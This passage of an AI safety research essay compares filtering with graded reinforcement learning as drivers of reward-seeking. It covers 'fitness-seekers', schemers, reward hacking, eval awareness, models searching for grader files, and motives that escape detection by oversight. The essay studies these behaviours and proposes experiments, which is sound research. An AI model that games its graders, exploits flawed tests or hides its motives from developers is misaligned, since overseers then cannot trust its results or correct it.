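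Prompts can also introduce reasoning about reward. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, the instruction to pass the tests ended with a warning that the model would otherwise not be rewarded, and the reasoning that warning prompted stayed in the answers that passed the filter.

Turner took the result as support for his view that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. A reader distinguished the claim that training on a written line of reasoning makes the model write that reasoning more often, which the experiment supports, from the claim that training strengthens whatever computation originally produced the text. Fine-tuning only has to make the text more probable, and the easiest way to do so may be to strengthen a different computation. If a model wrote an answer in order to pass the filter, a model trained on that answer may learn the words without the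 motive. This matters most when developers restart from the original weights each round, because they then discard the weights that held the motive.

Reasoning about the check can spread through a filter if it helps answers pass. Suppose a model begins 5% of its outputs by considering how its answer will be checked, and these pass 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If the model perfectly imitates the outputs that pass in each round, the share that begin this way rises to 7% after one round, 22% after five and 60% after ten. If the reasoning makes no difference to passing, its share stays at 5% on average. The spread of this way of working doesn't show that the model seeks selection, because it may think about the check only to find out what an unclear task requires.

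### Mallen's case for fitness-seekers

Alex Mallen, writing for Redwood Research in *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), starts from the behaviour that training favours and looks for the motives that could produce it. His argument has four steps:

1. Quite different motives can produce nearly the same behaviour in training, so selection on behaviour can't decide between them. Other properties, such as simplicity, have to.
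2. A single goal that applies in every context may have an advantage, because training reinforces it on every kind of task. A habit gets reinforced only where it is useful.
3. A schemer, meaning a model that wants to be selected only as a means to some long-term goal, also needs the reasoning that connects the two. Part of that reasoning concerns when to stop playing along. Training never uses this part, so it may wither.
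4. That leaves models that want selection, or something that leads closely to it, for its own sake. Mallen calls them fitness-seekers.

In this argument, reward is only one of several aims close to selection, and they become different goals when training uses a filter.

| Aim | What the model wants | What that means under a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | a high reward for the whole attempt | this output passes |
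| Return on the action | a high return for one action within the attempt | the same, because fine-tuning gives every token of a survivor the same weight |
| Reward relative to siblings | more reward than other samples for the same prompt | winning best-of-n, with nothing extra to gain under a fixed mark |
| Influence in deployment | to be what drives the AI's work after release | passing this filter, later rounds and the developer's own inspection |

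An action's return is its immediate reward plus all later rewards, with later ones usually counting for less. If an episode gives one point now and one point two steps later, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the first action has a return of 1.81 and the last a return of 1. In most language model training, the only reward comes at the end, so without discounting every action has the same return. A model that seeks a high return on its current action then behaves like one that seeks a high reward for the whole episode.

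Mallen also describes messier cases, such as a model that thinks of itself as a helpful assistant but has learned from training to believe that users want whatever gets rewarded. Such a model might behave better if someone convinced it that the user wanted something else.

He is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. Developers can use inoculation prompting, where the training prompt asks for or permits an exploit. A model that follows instructions can then use the exploit and do as well as a reward-seeker, so training has less reason to favour the reward-seeker. The programming experiment supports this, since removing the instruction before training led to more cheating than leaving it in.

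### Reward that counts only up to a point

Mallen's footnote on clipping is relevant to filters. Because PPO clips its updates, a model that valued return without limit would take bad gambles to get returns that bring no extra reinforcement. Mallen thinks training could instead produce a model that maximizes the expected value of u(return), where u rises with return but has an upper limit.

In the four-output example, the average score is 5.5. Suppose, for illustration, that each point above or below the average would change an output's probability by 10%, up to a limit of 20% in either direction.

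| Output | Score | Change without a limit | Change with the limit | Fixed mark of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | +45% | +20% | +67% |
| B | 7 | +15% | +15% | +67% |
| C | 6 | +5% | +5% | +67% |
| D | 3 | −25% | −20% | −100% |

Under the PPO limit, A's score of 10 is worth no more than a score of 7.5, but B still gains more than C. A fixed filter treats B and C the same as well. In this sense, a fixed pass mark is the extreme case of Mallen's bounded reward, with the pass-seeker's step function as u. The PPO limit applies to a single update, so the next batch can raise A's probability again, whereas a fixed filter never favours A over C, however many rounds are run. Best-of-n is different because it ranks each output against other outputs, so a higher score can always help.

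Such a filter would tend to remove a model's desire for the highest average score when a risky method scores higher on average but passes less often. This affects the form an existing desire for reward would take, but it is no reason to expect a model without that desire to acquire it.

### Whether one goal is cheaper than many habits

Mallen's second step relies on the advantage of a single goal. The main objection is that the goal helps learning only if it and its consequences take less information to encode than the habits they replace.

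Suppose, using invented numbers, that each task-specific habit takes a network 10 units to encode. A general desire to pass takes 30 units, plus 2 units per task for working out what the check rewards. With three tasks, the habits take less to encode (30 units against 36), but with twenty tasks the general desire does (70 against 200).

But the twenty habits may be the wrong comparison, because a model that already tries to do each task well has one general rule that covers all of them. Adding a desire to pass changes its behavior only on tasks where doing well differs from passing, and if these are rare, the extra goal may not help enough to outweigh its disadvantages. The objection is strongest for a filter with a sound verifier on one kind of task, such as checking final answers in mathematics. It is weaker for a large mixture of tasks whose checks all have different flaws, because working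 out each check could replace many separate tricks.

The same distinction determines how fast selection could favour such a goal. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs come from a disposition to seek passes and the rest from a disposition to do the task, and perfect imitation preserves both. If the pass-seeking outputs pass 99% of the time and the others 95%, the pass-seeking share is 1.2% after five rounds and reaches half only after 112. If the task is hard and the verifier easy to fool, so that pass-seeking outputs pass 50% of the time and the others 20%, the share is already about half after five rounds. So a few rounds with a reliable verifier would barely change how common the pass-seeking disposition is, and the model's earlier training would matter much more.

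### Reflection after training

Mallen has since said that his model of selection leaves out reflection, and that an AI's own deliberation might be the dominant cause of its motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* had already given two reasons why a desire for selection might not survive reflection. First, a model with a short-term goal, such as reward on the current attempt, has little reason to preserve that goal in future, so any long-term goals it also has may prevail. Second, a concept like reward is hard to apply in many situations outside training. For example, a model with full control over its own scoring would have to decide what its goal means.

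Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that motives could spread between running copies of a model through shared context or stored memories. An ambitious goal might need to arise in only one copy. A filter on training outputs doesn't affect this spread unless the developer also collects and filters outputs from deployment for another round of training. So even a correct account of which motives filtering favours might not predict what a model wants after a few months of deployment.

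### Evidence from filtered training

Most evidence on models that reason about their graders comes from reinforcement learning, but one earlier experiment used a filter throughout. *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (2024) describes 15 rounds of expert iteration on GPT-3.5 Turbo with best-of-5 selection, using 100 prompts per round from each of four datasets with deliberately flawed scoring. In one dataset, a person asks about an event they didn't see, and an answer scores 1 if it agrees with what that person believes. The model could reason in an unscored scratchpad.

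On four datasets it hadn't trained on, the model exploited the flawed scoring 2.6 times as often as before. The increase was one percentage point on a task where the model sorted a person's emails and could hide a complaint about its own conduct. It was 19 points on a task where the model chose between a good program that failed a faulty test and a list of special cases that passed every test. This second task is close to the choice between 408 and 418. In samples of reasoning labelled by GPT-4 Turbo, the trained model reasoned more often about how its answers would be evaluated and what its conversation partner believed.

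So a model trained only on text that passed a filter can come to reason more about evaluation, but the prompts had already brought up the subject. The system prompt told the model that its scratchpad was hidden from a "preference model", and the programming prompt told it to expect evaluation by the listed tests. The model may have treated passing those tests as part of its instructions, in which case it was following instructions when it chose the special-cased program.

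The same study also tested high-scoring exploits as examples, without repeated selection. GPT-4 wrote the examples after being told to seek approval, and a filter kept those that scored high. Fine-tuning on them, or placing 20 of them in the prompt, made the model exploit new tasks 1.3 to 2 times as often as the best baseline. Examples in a prompt don't change the weights, so at least part of the effect must come from a pattern that the model already knew and could recognise. This fits the idea that pretraining supplies the concept and filtering makes the model use it more.

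The experiment didn't test PPO or DPO, so it doesn't show whether a graded reward would have had a larger effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also several generations old, and the multiple-choice tasks were simple because it couldn't understand some of the harder ones.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Newer evidence concerns much stronger models. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, March 2026) describes "metagaming", which is reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. In its account of this work, OpenAI reports that over part of the capabilities training of o3 and newer models, the models reasoned more about how an environment was rewarded, graded or overseen, in capabilities tests and games as well as in alignment tests. The training used reinforcement learning rather than filtering.

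The rise in metagaming is weaker evidence about the models' motives than about their reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that metagaming is useful for many purposes, and that it may be hard to tell whether it reflects wanting reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. They also report that successful reward hacking stayed very low across the training environments over the same period, so reinforcement of successful cheats probably doesn't explain most of the rise. Thinking about the grader may instead have helped the models solve tasks honestly, or it may have accompanied other useful reasoning.

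*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether the published transcripts show as much as the study claims. In one of its examples, a late training version of o3 answers a question from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of what models know about themselves and their circumstances. Such questions invite a model to think about being tested. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a related difficulty. The model it examines reasons at such length about what its environment is "really about", including several layers of guesses about what the designers want it to think, that a reader can find support for nearly any interpretation.

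*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) puts awareness of being evaluated at 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for an experimental model trained with reinforcement learning. Some models looked for files such as "grader.py" during tests and reasoned about what the grader wanted. The two figures come from different models, so they can't show how much of the gap is due to the reinforcement learning. Hobbhahn also reports that removing this awareness led to more covert harmful behaviour and that adding it led to less.

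Behaviour that exploits a grader is also common. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, five of them unrelated to programming, in which a model can score highly through actions that the designers didn't intend. Every model they tested did this at non-negligible rates in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest rates and Claude models had the lowest. Either a bundle of habits or a desire for reward could produce this behaviour. Redwood Research considers current misbehaviour somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking.

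To separate motive from habit, an experimenter has to change what the model believes about its grading while keeping the task the same. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, measure reward-seeking with a method of this kind, contrastive synthetic document fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on invented documents can give two copies of a model different beliefs about what earns reward. If the copies then behave differently on the same task, their behaviour depends on those beliefs. Copies that only follow old habits should behave much the same. Højmark and colleagues motivate the work with an agent that earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right.

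### Filtering compared with graded reward

No published experiment appears to have trained two copies of the same model, one with a filter and one with a graded reward, and compared how strongly each seeks selection. The comparison therefore relies on arguments, which are mostly about how much selection takes place.

With a pass/fail score, filtering and reinforcement learning push the model in the same direction at first, so neither should favour selection-seeking more than the other early in training. Later, several features of filtering make selection-seeking less likely. Published filtering runs last a few rounds, while reinforcement learning often continues for hundreds of updates on fresh samples, so a slight advantage has more time to grow. Methods such as STaR restart from the original weights each round, so a motive has to form again from the surviving text. A fixed pass mark also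 gives no extra reward for exceeding it, so a model that seeks the highest score has no advantage over one that seeks only to pass.

These reasons are weaker for best-of-n when each round continues from the previous round's weights. The score needed to pass then rises as the model improves, and 15 rounds of best-of-5 select far more strongly than a few rounds with a fixed threshold. This would favour an aim closer to outscoring other samples than to getting a high reward. If the verifier has flaws, either method can quickly spread exploits, along with any motive that leads the model to find them more often.

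A developer might respond by also dropping every survivor that mentions the grader, but that would leave outputs from a model that aims to pass but doesn't write about it. In *Fitness-Seekers*, Redwood Research warns of the same effect in training generally, where selecting against fitness-seekers that developers can notice may leave a kind that is harder to notice, such as one that avoids anything that would stop its deployment.

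The missing experiment would take fairly little compute on small models. Xiong and colleagues have already trained the same models on the same mathematics problems with RAFT++ and with GRPO. A researcher could repeat this with a verifier that has a known flaw, stop both runs at the same accuracy, and count how often each model reasons about the check. The researcher could then use invented documents to inform each model that the check had changed. If the GRPO model changed its answers more than the RAFT++ model, that would be evidence that a graded reward is more likely than filtering to make a model seek a high score.
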